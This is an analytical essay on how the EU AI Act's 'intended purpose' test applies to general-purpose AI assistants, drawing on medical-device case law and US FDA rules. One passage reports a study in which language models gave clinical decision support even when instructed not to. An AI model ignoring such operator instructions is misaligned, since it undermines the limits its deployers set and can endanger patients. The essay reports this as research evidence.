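# Determining the intended purpose of general-purpose AI for risk regulation

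## Why the risk tier of an AI product depends on its purpose

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024. It places heavier duties on AI products that pose greater risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A product's risk tier usually depends on its intended purpose, which is roughly the use that the company behind it intends and describes in its documents and advertising. This works well for a product with one job, such as a program that scores loan applicants, but less well for a general-purpose assistant, a chatbot that can attempt almost any task a user describes.

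Suppose the owner of a small firm asks a general-purpose AI assistant to write a birthday poem for a colleague, then pastes in forty job applications and asks for the best five. The poem raises no special concern. Ranking job applicants is on the EU AI Act's list of sensitive uses, and a product intended for it will have to meet strict requirements before anyone may sell it in the EU. The owner used the same model and the same text box for both tasks, so the assistant's risk tier depends on whether ranking applicants is part of its intended purpose.

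### The risk tiers

Under Recital 26 of the AI Act, rules should match "the intensity and scope of the risks" that AI systems can generate. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview presents a pyramid of four risk levels. The top level consists of nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The second level is high-risk systems, which companies may sell if the systems meet the Act's requirements. The third level is limited-risk systems, which carry transparency duties. For example, a company whose product generates text or images must mark the output as artificial. The company behind a general-purpose assistant has at least this duty, whatever the assistant's purpose. The bottom level covers all other systems.

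Purpose matters even for the Act's bans, though it is not always the only test. The ninth ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company breaks it by selling a system with that purpose, or by selling a system with some other purpose if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. The Act's list of sensitive uses has no equivalent of this second ground, so whether a system falls within the list depends heavily on its intended purpose.

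### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route, in Article 6(1) of the Act, is based on product safety law. The AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I. That product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body before it goes on sale. Annex I lists 20 laws, including those on toys, radio equipment and medical devices, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. One of the Commission's examples is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

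In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "AI Omnibus", which redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. According to a recital, the provider determines this purpose. A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property, regardless of its intended purpose. A feature that a manufacturer adds purely for convenience is therefore outside the definition unless its failure would create such a danger. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a separate regime, in which machinery law will contain equivalent requirements by August 2028.

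Chatbots are seldom safety components, so the relevant route for a general-purpose assistant is the second, in Article 6(2), which makes a system high-risk if it appears in Annex III. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Nearly every entry depends on what a system is "intended to be used" for. For example, point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

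Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because its provider intends it only for a narrow procedural task or for preparing an assessment that someone else will make. The Commission's draft examples for hiring include a tool that schedules interviews and one that checks an applicant's professional accreditation against an official register. A provider that relies on this exception must document its reasoning and register the system. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates traits such as their work performance. The Commission also considers a tool ineligible if it scores applicants' answers to decide who gets an interview, because the scores materially influence the outcome.

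### What high-risk status costs a provider

The provider of a high-risk AI product must run a risk management process for as long as the product exists, identifying ways it could do harm and reassessing them as they change. The data used to train and test the product must meet quality criteria, which include checks for bias. Before the product goes on sale, the provider must write technical documentation that shows an authority how it complies, and instructions that let customers interpret its output. The system must log events automatically, people must be able to oversee it effectively, and it must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

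Article 16 also imposes the usual duties of product regulation. The provider must have a quality management system, complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements, sign a declaration, apply the CE mark, and enter the system in a register. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can currently need an outside assessor, so the maker of a hiring tool does its own assessment. A provider that neglects these duties risks a fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under Article 99 of the Artificial Intelligence Act, compared with EUR 35 million or 7% for a banned practice.

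Several of these duties make sense only once somebody has fixed the system's purpose. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability "to achieve its intended purpose", so nobody can measure performance without first knowing what the system is for. The maker of a CV-ranking tool can collect old applications and check whether the tool marks down women or people with disabilities. Providers of assistants care how purpose is defined in large part because, if it covered everything an assistant can do, they would have to run similar checks for hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, asylum files and every other use in Annex III.

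None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The AI Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Systems already on the market when the duties start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. It is unclear how much this exemption helps the makers of assistants, because they often replace the underlying model, and a new model looks like a significant design change.

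### Providers, deployers, models and systems

The Act assigns duties to several parties, which Article 3 defines. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for payment or for free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. The firm owner with the forty applications is a deployer, while someone at home who asks for a poem is neither a provider nor a deployer.

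Article 3 also separates models from systems. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. A general-purpose AI system is a product that is based on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. Roughly, the model is the trained network, and the system is that network together with an interface, standing instructions, filters and anything else the company has added. A chatbot, a coding tool and a recruitment platform may all use the same model. The company that builds the recruitment platform is the provider of that system even if it bought the model from someone else.

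Since August 2025, Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act have required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training content and comply with copyright law, with further duties for models that pose systemic risks. These duties apply whatever the model is for. The Act classifies only systems as high-risk, so a model by itself can't be high-risk, even if it is good at ranking applicants. Its purpose becomes relevant to the risk tier once someone turns it into a product.

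The provider is the first to judge a system's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, providers classify their own systems and market surveillance authorities supervise them. For many assistants, the supervisor will be the Commission, because the Omnibus gave its AI Office exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer.

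### Why the law looks to the use

The argument for regulating AI by its purpose is that the same technique can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. For example, a program might compare a person's skills and experience with job descriptions and rank the matches. In the draft examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, this program is high-risk when it ranks candidates for a recruiter. It is not high-risk when it ranks vacancies for a candidate, who starts it, controls it and alone sees the result. It is high-risk again when an employment agency's caseworkers use it to suggest vacancies to jobseekers. The computation may hardly differ between the three uses, but they differ in who acts on the ranking and what a person could lose as a result.

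The Commission's general argument for the AI Act is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, "such as in a hiring decision". Using AI to write a poem does not create that problem. A law that regulated the underlying technique regardless of its purpose would either place needless restrictions on writing poems or leave job applicants without enough protection.

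The argument so far concerns actual use, but Annex III refers to intended use. This is mainly because a provider has to do the risk management, testing and conformity assessment before the product reaches the market, when nobody has used it and the provider's plans are among the few facts available. With a single-purpose product, intended and actual use rarely differ, since people who buy CV-ranking software rank CVs with it. Even officials treat the two ideas as interchangeable. The Bundesnetzagentur describes Annex III systems in one sentence as those "intended to be used" in a sensitive area and in the next as those that somebody uses there. With an assistant, the two can differ completely, because its provider may never have thought about hiring, or may have forbidden using it for that purpose, while thousands of employers rank applicants with it every week.

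### Five cases

Five cases, all about ranking job applicants, separate the facts that might matter.

| Case | The product | What the provider tells the market | What happens with hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An assistant | It is for everything, without limits | The provider neither singles hiring out nor excludes it |
| B | An assistant | The terms of service exclude hiring, but the adverts show the assistant ranking applicants | Customers see both messages |
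| C | An assistant | All the materials exclude hiring | The assistant refuses requests to rank applicants |
| D | The assistant from Case C | The same as in Case C | An employer gets it to rank applicants anyway |
| E | An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run | Nothing about its use | Whoever downloads it decides |

Cases A and B are close to ordinary commercial practice. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observes that many providers of general-purpose AI market their products for a wide range of uses, explicitly including human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decision-making. In Case B, the provider has also published two conflicting statements, so even someone who treats the provider's word as final must choose between them. In Case C, the provider's statements are consistent with each other and with how the product behaves.

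Case D keeps the product from Case C and changes only what one customer does with it. The two cases can have different answers only if purpose belongs to the use rather than the product. In Case E, there are no statements from the provider. Case E also raises the prior question of whether a downloadable model is a system, because it may not yet be one.

There are four main candidates for what determines the purpose in these cases. The first is the intention of whoever designed or supplied the product, which is the starting point for both the Act's definition and one family of philosophical theories about made objects. That answer favours the provider in Case C but is hard to apply in Case E, where there is little such intention to identify. The second is what people use the product for, so an assistant that recruiters rely on every day could come to be for recruitment, even against its maker's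 wishes. The third is the product's capability. Its purpose would then include every use that its abilities make feasible and foreseeable, which for a good assistant is a very wide range. The fourth is whoever redirects the product to a new end. In Case D that is the employer, who might then have to take on the duties of a provider.

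## How product law defines intended purpose

The AI Act lets the provider decide what a system is for, within limits. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", and the rest of the definition restricts which sources can be used to establish that intention. The wording closely follows EU medical device law, which companies have litigated for more than twenty years. The rulings in those cases do not bind courts interpreting the AI Act, but they are the closest precedent available.

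### The definition, phrase by phrase

Under Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act, the provider determines a system's intended purpose. If an employer buys an assistant to rank applicants, the employer's purpose does not count. Neither does the purpose of the company that trained the underlying model, if a different company sells the finished system. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the Act for defining reasonably foreseeable misuse (roughly, predictable use outside the intended purpose) without explaining whether the provider, the deployer or a third party determines that purpose, although Article 3(12) does specify the provider.

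The law firm's other complaint, which is harder to dismiss, is that it is unclear whether a company has to state its intent in advance or whether an authority can infer "oblique intent". In criminal law, people obliquely intend a result if they do not aim at it but know that their actions are virtually certain to cause it. In this sense, a company that sells an assistant to hundreds of recruitment agencies might intend them to rank applicants with it, even if the company never mentions applicants.

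The phrase "as specified in the information supplied by the provider" weighs against inferring an intended purpose from the provider's private intentions, because an intention counts only once the provider has put it into its materials. If a chief executive privately hopes that recruiters will become the main customers for the company's AI assistant, but nothing the company produces mentions recruitment, then recruitment is not part of the intended purpose. If the marketing department runs adverts in which the assistant ranks applicants, those adverts count even if the chief executive opposed them.

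Lawyers call a test of intent subjective if it depends on what someone actually thought, and objective if it depends on what an outsider could conclude from the evidence. Article 3(12) mixes the two, because only the provider can set the purpose, but an outsider must be able to identify it from the provider's materials. Dessislava Savova, a partner at Clifford Chance, says in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that a provider that merely fails to prevent a high-risk use can argue that it did not design the system for that use. The provider loses that argument, she says, if its own documentation refers to the use.

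Intended purpose is determined from the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation. A purpose that appears only in the technical documentation still counts, even though that documentation is mainly for the authorities. Terms of service and usage policies are not listed, so they count only if they qualify as instructions or statements. The definition does not rank the materials in case they conflict. Because it joins them with "as well as", a provider might argue that a use must appear in all of them. But a company could then advertise its assistant to recruiters and escape the legal consequences by leaving recruitment out of the technical documentation, so it is more sensible to treat any one of the materials as enough.

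A purpose is more than a task because it also includes "the specific context and conditions of use". Ranking applicants for warehouse jobs, with a recruiter reviewing every result, is much closer to a purpose in the Act's sense than simply ranking people by their skills. A provider can narrow its responsibility by specifying the context and conditions, for example by limiting a hiring tool to the languages and occupations it has been tested on. The maker of a general assistant would lose customers by setting such limits, but "any task, in any setting" is hard to describe as a specific context.

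### The medical device model

The EU's 1993 directive on medical devices defined intended purpose as the use for which a device is intended according to the manufacturer's labelling, instructions "and/or" promotional material. It also divided devices into four risk classes and made the classification depend on intended purpose, much as the AI Act does with its risk tiers. Both provisions appear in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), known to lawyers as Snitem. The Medical Devices Regulation, which replaced the directive, adds the manufacturer's clinical evaluation to the materials that define intended purpose.

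In medical device law, intended purpose also helps determine whether a product is a medical device at all. A flat wooden stick is a device if a company sells it to doctors for examining throats, but craft material if the company sells it to schools. A manufacturer that intends no medical purpose for its product therefore avoids the whole regime, which is why competitors have gone to court over what a product is for.

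### Brain Products and the right to exclude a use

BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold researchers ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. According to Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012), BioSemi's website and promotional material described it as "not designed or intended to be used for diagnosis or treatment of disease". Brain Products, which sold a similar, certified device for clinical use, sued BioSemi in Germany for selling ActiveTwo without certification. It argued that ActiveTwo needed certification because it could be used for diagnosis, regardless of how BioSemi marketed it.

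The directive's wording gave Brain Products a serious argument. Two of its four categories of medical device concerned disease, injury and handicap, but another covered products for investigating "a physiological process", without mentioning illness. A machine that records brain activity during a psychology experiment fits that description. In *Messgerät* (2011), Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice and leaned towards Brain Products. The German judges noted that breast implants count as medical devices even when used for purely cosmetic reasons. In their view, a manufacturer's statement of purpose should determine only whether a product fits one of the categories. If it does, the manufacturer should not be able to undo that classification by excluding medical use, because it had no right to waive patients' high level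 of protection under the directive.

The Court of Justice disagreed in November 2012. According to Covington, it found that the name "medical device" would make little sense for products without a medical use. It added that the directive consistently refers to patients, whereas ActiveTwo's subjects were healthy volunteers. It also relied on a 2007 recital under which "software for general purposes" is not a medical device merely because someone uses it in healthcare. A product therefore needs no certificate if its manufacturer did not conceive it for medical purposes.

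Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the Court, had proposed an exception. William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices* reports that he thought a product whose nature allows only medical use is a medical device even if the manufacturer does not describe it as one. But he rejected a purely objective test because it would make research products impossible to market. The Court did not take up the exception. Covington notes that it is also unclear what happens if a manufacturer labels a product as non-medical and then sells it to a hospital for medical use.

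When the case returned to Germany, the Bundesgerichtshof ruled for BioSemi in *Messgerät II* (2013) but attached conditions. A product's intended purpose depends on the manufacturer's subjective purpose, as the intended buyers understand it from the labelling, instructions and advertising. If a product could serve both medical and other purposes, the manufacturer may exclude the medical ones, provided the exclusion is clear to buyers and not arbitrary. An exclusion is arbitrary if it is scientifically untenable or contradictory.

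BioSemi met both conditions comfortably. Its buyers were scientists who knew electrophysiology and could easily see that the system was for research only. As sold, ActiveTwo also could not diagnose anything, since a buyer would have had to install a conversion program and add diagnostic software from other companies. The maker of a general-purpose assistant, by contrast, sells it to the general public, and users can ask it to rank applicants or interpret symptoms in the same text box they use for everything else. The ruling allows the maker of a versatile product to exclude a use, but BioSemi's exclusion was unusually credible.

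### Snitem and the purpose of a single function

In Snitem, the manufacturer wanted its product classed as a medical device. A 2014 French decree required makers of software that helps doctors prescribe drugs to obtain a national certificate. Philips France and Snitem, an association of medical technology companies, challenged the decree, arguing that some of this software already carried the CE mark as a medical device and that member states may not create further obstacles for such devices. According to Taylor Wessing's *Advocate General considers prescription support software to be a medical device* (2017), French authorities did not regard prescribing tools as medical devices, though British guidance supported classing ICCA, the Philips product, as one.

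Following Brain Products, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that use in a medical setting is not enough to make software a device, because the purpose defined by the manufacturer must be specifically medical. Software meets this condition if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering and warns of contraindications, interactions or excessive doses. Software that only stores or transmits patient data, or only names a generic equivalent, does not. The Court also held that a device need not act directly on the body, because the EU legislature had focused on the software's purpose rather than on how it produces its effects.

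The judges insisted that the manufacturer defines the purpose, but they based their reasoning on what the software did with patient data, not on a manual or advert. This hardly matters for prescribing software, which does what its maker sells it to do. If a court reasoned the same way about an AI assistant, it would find medical, hiring and legal purposes as soon as the assistant could do those kinds of work.

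The judgment also held that one medical function is enough to bring software with several functions within the directive, but only for that function. If a package contains medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones need the CE mark, and the manufacturer must identify the boundaries between them. By analogy, a company that sells an assistant for hiring could not escape the high-risk tier by pointing to the assistant's many harmless uses. Confining the company's duties to a hiring module would be much harder, because the same network writes poems and ranks applicants, and there may be no boundary to identify.

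### Stated purpose against actual function

The Court returned to the subject on 2 July 2026, in a case about hospital wristbands. Zebra Technologies made plastic bands on which hospitals could print a patient's details, and the distributor Diagramm Halbach sold them to a German nursing service without checking for a CE mark. In its promotional material, Zebra cited statistics on medical errors and said that the wristbands help staff give the right drug to the right patient. A German association for fair competition argued that these claims gave the wristbands a medical purpose.

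Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) explains that the Court rejected the argument on two grounds. First, only statements about a product's use determine its purpose, and Zebra had described the wristbands' use solely as identifying patients. The error statistics were context that helped to sell the wristbands. Second, a product must also be objectively capable of a medical function, and a blank wristband does no more than a name badge. If the first ground carries over to the AI Act, an advert in which an assistant ranks applicants helps to establish a hiring purpose, but an advert about the hours recruiters lose to paperwork probably does not.

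Lawyers disagree about how far the second ground reaches. Heuking's *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools?* (2026) argues that the objective test works in both directions, so manufacturers also cannot avoid regulation by leaving out any mention of a medical purpose. Osborne Clarke likewise warns that deleting medical language will not take a genuine device outside the law. Yet if a device needs both a stated medical purpose and a medical function, a product with the function but no such statement does not qualify. Heuking's reading works only if a court may infer the purpose from the function, as the judges in Snitem came close to doing. The wristbands failed on both grounds, so the Court did not have to decide this question.

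German sources give some support to the stricter view. Digitalzentrum Chemnitz's *Nachgelesen MedizinprodukteVO*, a guide for businesses, warns that the notice "not a medical device" is usually not enough if the product's functions, presentation or user guidance suggest medical use, and it recommends particular care with AI systems. This fits the rule in *Messgerät II* that a contradictory exclusion of medical use is arbitrary, but the disclaimer in that case matched the product, so the judges did not have to strike it down.

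In June 2024 a Hamburg appeal court gave more weight to a product's actual function, though the dispute was about risk class, not a disclaimer. CMS's *OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software* describes an app that lets patients send a dermatologist photographs of their skin and a completed questionnaire. Its maker had put it in the lowest class, which requires no outside assessor, arguing that the app only passes information on. The court prohibited its sale without certification in a higher class because dermatologists based their diagnoses on what the app delivered, often on nothing else, and the app chose its questions according to the patient's earlier answers. The maker was free to describe what the app was for, but it was up to the court to decide the legal consequences of that description.

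### The US rule on intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, allows a wider range of evidence of intended use. Section 801.4 of Title 21 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. Evidence of this intent can include their spoken or written statements, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its distribution. A use that a firm neither labels nor advertises can count if the firm knows that others offer or use the product for that purpose. A distributor who intends a different use from the manufacturer's must supply labelling to match.

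Doctors often use an authorised device for a purpose that the FDA has not authorised, which is known as off-label use, and manufacturers tend to hear about it. The old rule, quoted in FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, required a manufacturer who knew of such a use to provide adequate labelling for it, so knowledge alone seemed to create responsibility. The FDA proposed removing that provision in 2015 and did so with *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021). A firm's knowledge that health care providers use its authorised device off-label is no longer enough on its own to establish a new intended use.

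A firm's knowledge remains relevant alongside other evidence, and critics think this makes the rule hard to apply. Sidley's *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations Affect Drug and Medical Device Companies* (2021) argues that the FDA has replaced a test based mainly on a firm's claims with a broader and possibly "standardless" one. The rule's protection is also limited to health care providers' use of devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from premarket notification, so it offers little to the maker of an unauthorised product that patients use at home.

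| | AI Act | EU medical device law | US device rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose intention counts | The provider's | The manufacturer's | That of whoever is responsible for the labelling |
| Where to look for it | Instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements, technical documentation | Label, instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements, clinical evaluation | Any statements, the product's design, the circumstances of distribution |
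| Role of the product's abilities | No separate test in Article 3(12) | The product must also be capable of a medical function | Design is evidence of intent |
| Role of known use outside the label | Not on the list | Not on the list | Evidence, but not enough alone for off-label use of an authorised device by health care providers |

### Chatbots that give medical advice

General-purpose chatbots are difficult for both regimes to handle, because people ask them for medical advice even though their makers do not sell them as medical devices. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies health care safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. According to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*, ECRI noted that ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok are neither designed nor regulated for health care and sometimes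 give dangerous answers.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether two popular language models would give clinical decision support of the kind the FDA regulates. In simulations of how a clinician might use them, both readily did so across a range of scenarios. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any language model for this purpose. According to *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, published by Penn LDI, where Weissman is a senior fellow, the models gave such output even when the researchers told them not to, most often in simulated emergencies.

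The experiment is good evidence of what the models could do, and it shows that instructing a model to refrain from a use may not prevent that use. Models have changed a great deal since the results appeared in March 2025, so the results do not establish how often a current assistant would ignore such an instruction. They are also not direct evidence of intent. Weissman and colleagues call for regulation if hospitals or others formally deploy language models for clinical use, and Penn LDI thinks the models would probably meet the criteria for a device if companies marketed them for clinical decisions. Both conditions concern what someone does with the model or claims about it, as well as what it can produce.

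US law would let the FDA go further. The maker of a popular chatbot almost certainly knows that people ask it about their symptoms, and the 2021 protection does not cover a product that has never had authorisation or an exemption. The FDA could therefore cite the maker's knowledge, together with any design choices that favour medical use, as evidence of objective intent. But the maker also knows that people use the chatbot for tax returns, divorce papers and homework. If knowing about a use were enough to make it an intended use, a general-purpose chatbot would have nearly every intended use, and the FDA would be regulating a product whose medical function is a small part of what it does.

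That difficulty is smaller for a product made specifically for health. Writing for Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center in May, Martin and Peile (2026) argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them for care. They call it an unregulated medical device and want the FDA to intervene. A company that offers a separate health product has at least told the market that the product is for health, though it could still argue that general health information is different from diagnosis.

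In 2026, EU law is clearer about the intended purpose of specialised tools than of general ones. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* applies the wristband ruling to AI and recommends classifying a product function by function. A tool that transcribes a consultation and drafts a referral letter can remain administrative, but one that ranks possible diagnoses or suggests a dose is more likely to be a medical device. Heuking draws a similar line. *Walking backward to ensure risk management of large language models in medicine* examines the case of a company that adapts a general model to one medical task. Device law can also accommodate this case, because the company has chosen a purpose and can make and test claims about it.

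The EU precedents conflict when applied to a general assistant. If a user describes a patient's symptoms and the assistant returns a likely diagnosis, it does more than store or transmit data, so it has the kind of function that mattered in Snitem. But its maker may have stated no medical purpose, and the recital on general-purpose software favours the maker. A disclaimer would easily satisfy part of the German test, because an assistant has obvious non-medical uses. But the disclaimer might be contradictory if the assistant still offers diagnoses to anyone who asks.

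### What the precedents assume about the product

Use in a sensitive setting does not by itself create an intended purpose, and this is the principle that transfers most easily to hiring. An assistant does not become a recruitment product under Article 3(12) merely because recruiters have started using it. A provider can also exclude recruitment if it does so clearly and consistently. The provider's position is therefore stronger in Case C, where the assistant refuses to rank applicants, than in Case B, where the adverts contradict the terms.

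A maker's silence about a use is harder to interpret. If a maker describes a brain recorder as a research instrument, buyers understand that other uses are outside its purpose. But buyers of an assistant advertised for drafting emails and planning holidays do not conclude that it is only for those tasks. These are examples of what the assistant can do, so a court could not treat every unmentioned use as excluded.

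The 2007 recital is similarly awkward to apply to AI assistants. The obvious example of general-purpose software in a hospital at that time was a spreadsheet or word processor. Such software might store a diagnosis, but a doctor made the diagnosis, so there was little reason to regulate the software as a medical device. An assistant is also general-purpose software on a literal reading, but it can make the diagnosis itself, or rank applicants in an employer's office. The recital's wording therefore protects the assistant's maker even where the reason for that protection no longer applies.

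## Whether "general purpose" names one purpose, many or none

In Case A, the provider markets an assistant for everything, without limits. The provider's materials are consistent, so the difficulty is what "everything" means. It could mean one abstract purpose, such as producing text on request, or a long list of specific purposes, from writing birthday poems to ranking job applicants. It could also mean that the assistant has no purpose until somebody gives it a task.

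| Reading | Purpose of the assistant in Case A | Match with Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Producing text on request | Never |
| List | Writing poems, ranking applicants, marking exams and so on | Always |
| No purpose | None until someone supplies one | The provider has nothing to compare with the list |

### Testing the three readings

The abstract reading has some support in the text, since Article 3(12) refers to "the use" in the singular and does not require that use to be narrow. "Producing text on request" also describes everything the assistant does. But no entry in Annex III concerns producing text, so on this reading the assistant could never be high-risk, even if every recruitment agency in Europe relied on it. The same reasoning would exempt specialised products. The maker of a CV-ranking tool could describe the tool as sorting documents by their similarity to a query,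 which Annex III does not mention either. The abstract reading also makes the Act's notion of performance useless, because an assistant that always put the worst applicants first would still be producing text on request.

On the list reading, an assistant offered for every task is intended for hiring, because hiring is one of those tasks. The European Commission's draft classification guidelines come close to this view. Under them, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". The word "deemed" lets an authority treat the provider as intending a use without showing that anyone at the company had it in mind.

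Taken literally, the list reading would mean that a company advertising its system "for everything" was selling a prohibited product, because "everything" includes social scoring, which the Act bans. Hardly anyone would read an advert that way. A gift voucher valid for anything in a department store is not a voucher for a lawnmower, although its owner may spend it on one. Similarly, a provider can let customers choose the task without intending every task they might choose. The list therefore needs a limit, and the Commission's draft suggests one by applying its rule "in particular" to high-risk uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Ranking applicants clearly passes that test, but the test infers intended purpose largely from the product's abilities, whereas Article 3(12) bases it on the provider's statements.

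Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, defend the no-purpose reading, arguing that a general-purpose system is one without an intended purpose in the Act's sense. This matches how people use assistants, since a firm owner who asks one to screen forty job applications seems to decide what it is for while typing the request. But a system is high-risk under Annex III only if it has a listed purpose, so on this reading the assistant would not be high-risk by default, and any provider duties would fall on whoever later gave it the purpose of hiring.

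Other definitions in Article 3, as published by the European Commission, make little sense for a product with no purpose. A company puts a system into service by supplying it for first use "for its intended purpose", which would be impossible if the system had none. Instructions for use are meant to inform the deployer of that purpose. The no-purpose reading also fits Case A poorly, because the provider has told the market something. It fits the open-weight model in Case E better, because its provider has stated no use.

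On any of these readings, little counts as misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose. If the purpose is producing text, or everything, nothing a user types can fall outside it, and if the system has no purpose, no use can be outside it either.

### Levels of description

The three readings differ mainly in how they describe what the assistant does. When it ranks forty applications, it generates text from a prompt, orders the applicants by how well they fit the job, and influences who gets an interview. All three descriptions are true, but only the last two resemble anything in Annex III.

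Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, borrows a distinction from the philosophy of technology between a product's technical, use and social functions. Technical functions are its core operations, use functions are the practical things people can do with it, and social functions are the roles it takes on in society through people's interactions with it. ChatGPT has a clear technical function, generating text from prompts, but it can also act as a "virtual therapist" or a stern reviewer of scientific papers. Ferrario suggests that answering questions, automating workflows and providing comfort on a bad day may all be its intended purposes.

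The hiring entry in Annex III combines a use function, analysing and filtering applications, with a social function, selecting people for jobs. A purely technical description can't match that entry, even if it is accurate. The abstract reading therefore depends on describing the assistant at the technical level, while the list reading describes it at the level of use. The no-purpose reading is most plausible at the social level, because an assistant has no role in selecting anyone until an employer relies on its answers.

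Product law usually uses more specific descriptions than the technical one. Boine and Rolnick give the example of geotextiles, which are permeable synthetic fabrics for reinforcing or draining ground. One European standard applies to geotextiles for roads and another to geotextiles for dams, so a manufacturer can't identify the right standard just by saying that its fabric reinforces ground. They also describe a French court that cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres taller than advertised. The extra height would not have mattered for most purposes, but the seller had sold the pony for competitions with a height limit.

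Article 3(12) supports the same conclusion, because it makes the specific context of use part of the purpose. This is a better objection to the abstract reading than the fact that the reading is convenient for providers. But the Act doesn't specify how specific a purpose must be. "Help with office work" describes a use in a setting, and it covers ranking job applicants without mentioning that task. Ferrario notes that a function can be specified broadly or finely, and that a broader specification covers a wider class of products. A provider could therefore avoid Annex III by choosing a description slightly broader than its entries. In its draft, the Commission tries to prevent this by asking providers of systems intended for several contexts to describe those contexts, so that an authority can see whether any of them is high-risk.

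Ferrario, whose main subject is when an updated system still counts as the same system, goes further and recommends that providers document all three kinds of function in the conformity assessment, list non-compliant uses as fully as they can, and test the system in different social roles before selling it. Documenting all three kinds would stop a provider from reporting only the most convenient one. In Case A, for example, the provider would have to document that the assistant can rank applicants and that employers may use it to screen them.

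The recommendation comes too late in the process to settle Case A. Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment, so the provider would document the functions after making the classification that depends on them. Regulators could fix this by requiring every provider of a general-purpose system to write the same document before classification. Length is a harder problem, since nobody can list every role an assistant might play. Ferrario concedes that the documentation burden for generative systems "may easily become prohibitive". A shorter document that covered only the uses in Annex III would be more realistic and would contain most of what an authority needs to determine the risk tier.

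### A knife, a multi-tool and a computer

A knife has countless uses, but people say its purpose is cutting without listing bread, rope and cardboard. This is harmless because a knife's safety depends on much the same things, such as a firm handle and a strong blade, whatever its owner cuts. An AI assistant's risks vary much more with its use. A tendency to prefer men's names matters little when the assistant is naming characters in a bedtime story, but it could keep women from getting jobs when the assistant is ranking applicants.

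Reading "general purpose" as a list of purposes suits a multi-tool, because its manufacturer chose to include a blade, a screwdriver and a bottle opener and can test each one. An AI assistant has no separate part for each use, and its provider does not know everything it can do, although the provider's page of suggested uses can make it look similar.

The no-purpose reading works best for a computer. A computer cannot rank job applicants until someone writes and installs a program to do it, so its manufacturer leaves the purpose and most of the ability to others. The software company that supplies them is an obvious party to regulate. With an AI assistant, the employer supplies the purpose in a sentence, but the assistant could already rank applicants when the provider sold it. There is no separate software company to test the ranking for bias. If the assistant had no purpose until the employer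 typed that sentence, the first party with a relevant purpose would be the employer, who cannot retrain the model or inspect its training data.

For Case A, the list reading is the most defensible of the three, provided something limits the list. One might expect the Act's definitions of general-purpose AI to do so.

### Ability in one definition, intention in another

The definitions of general-purpose models and systems both depend on what the technology can do. Article 3(63) requires a model to display "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how it reaches the market. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 3(66) requires a system to have "the capability to serve a variety of purposes", either directly or as part of other systems.

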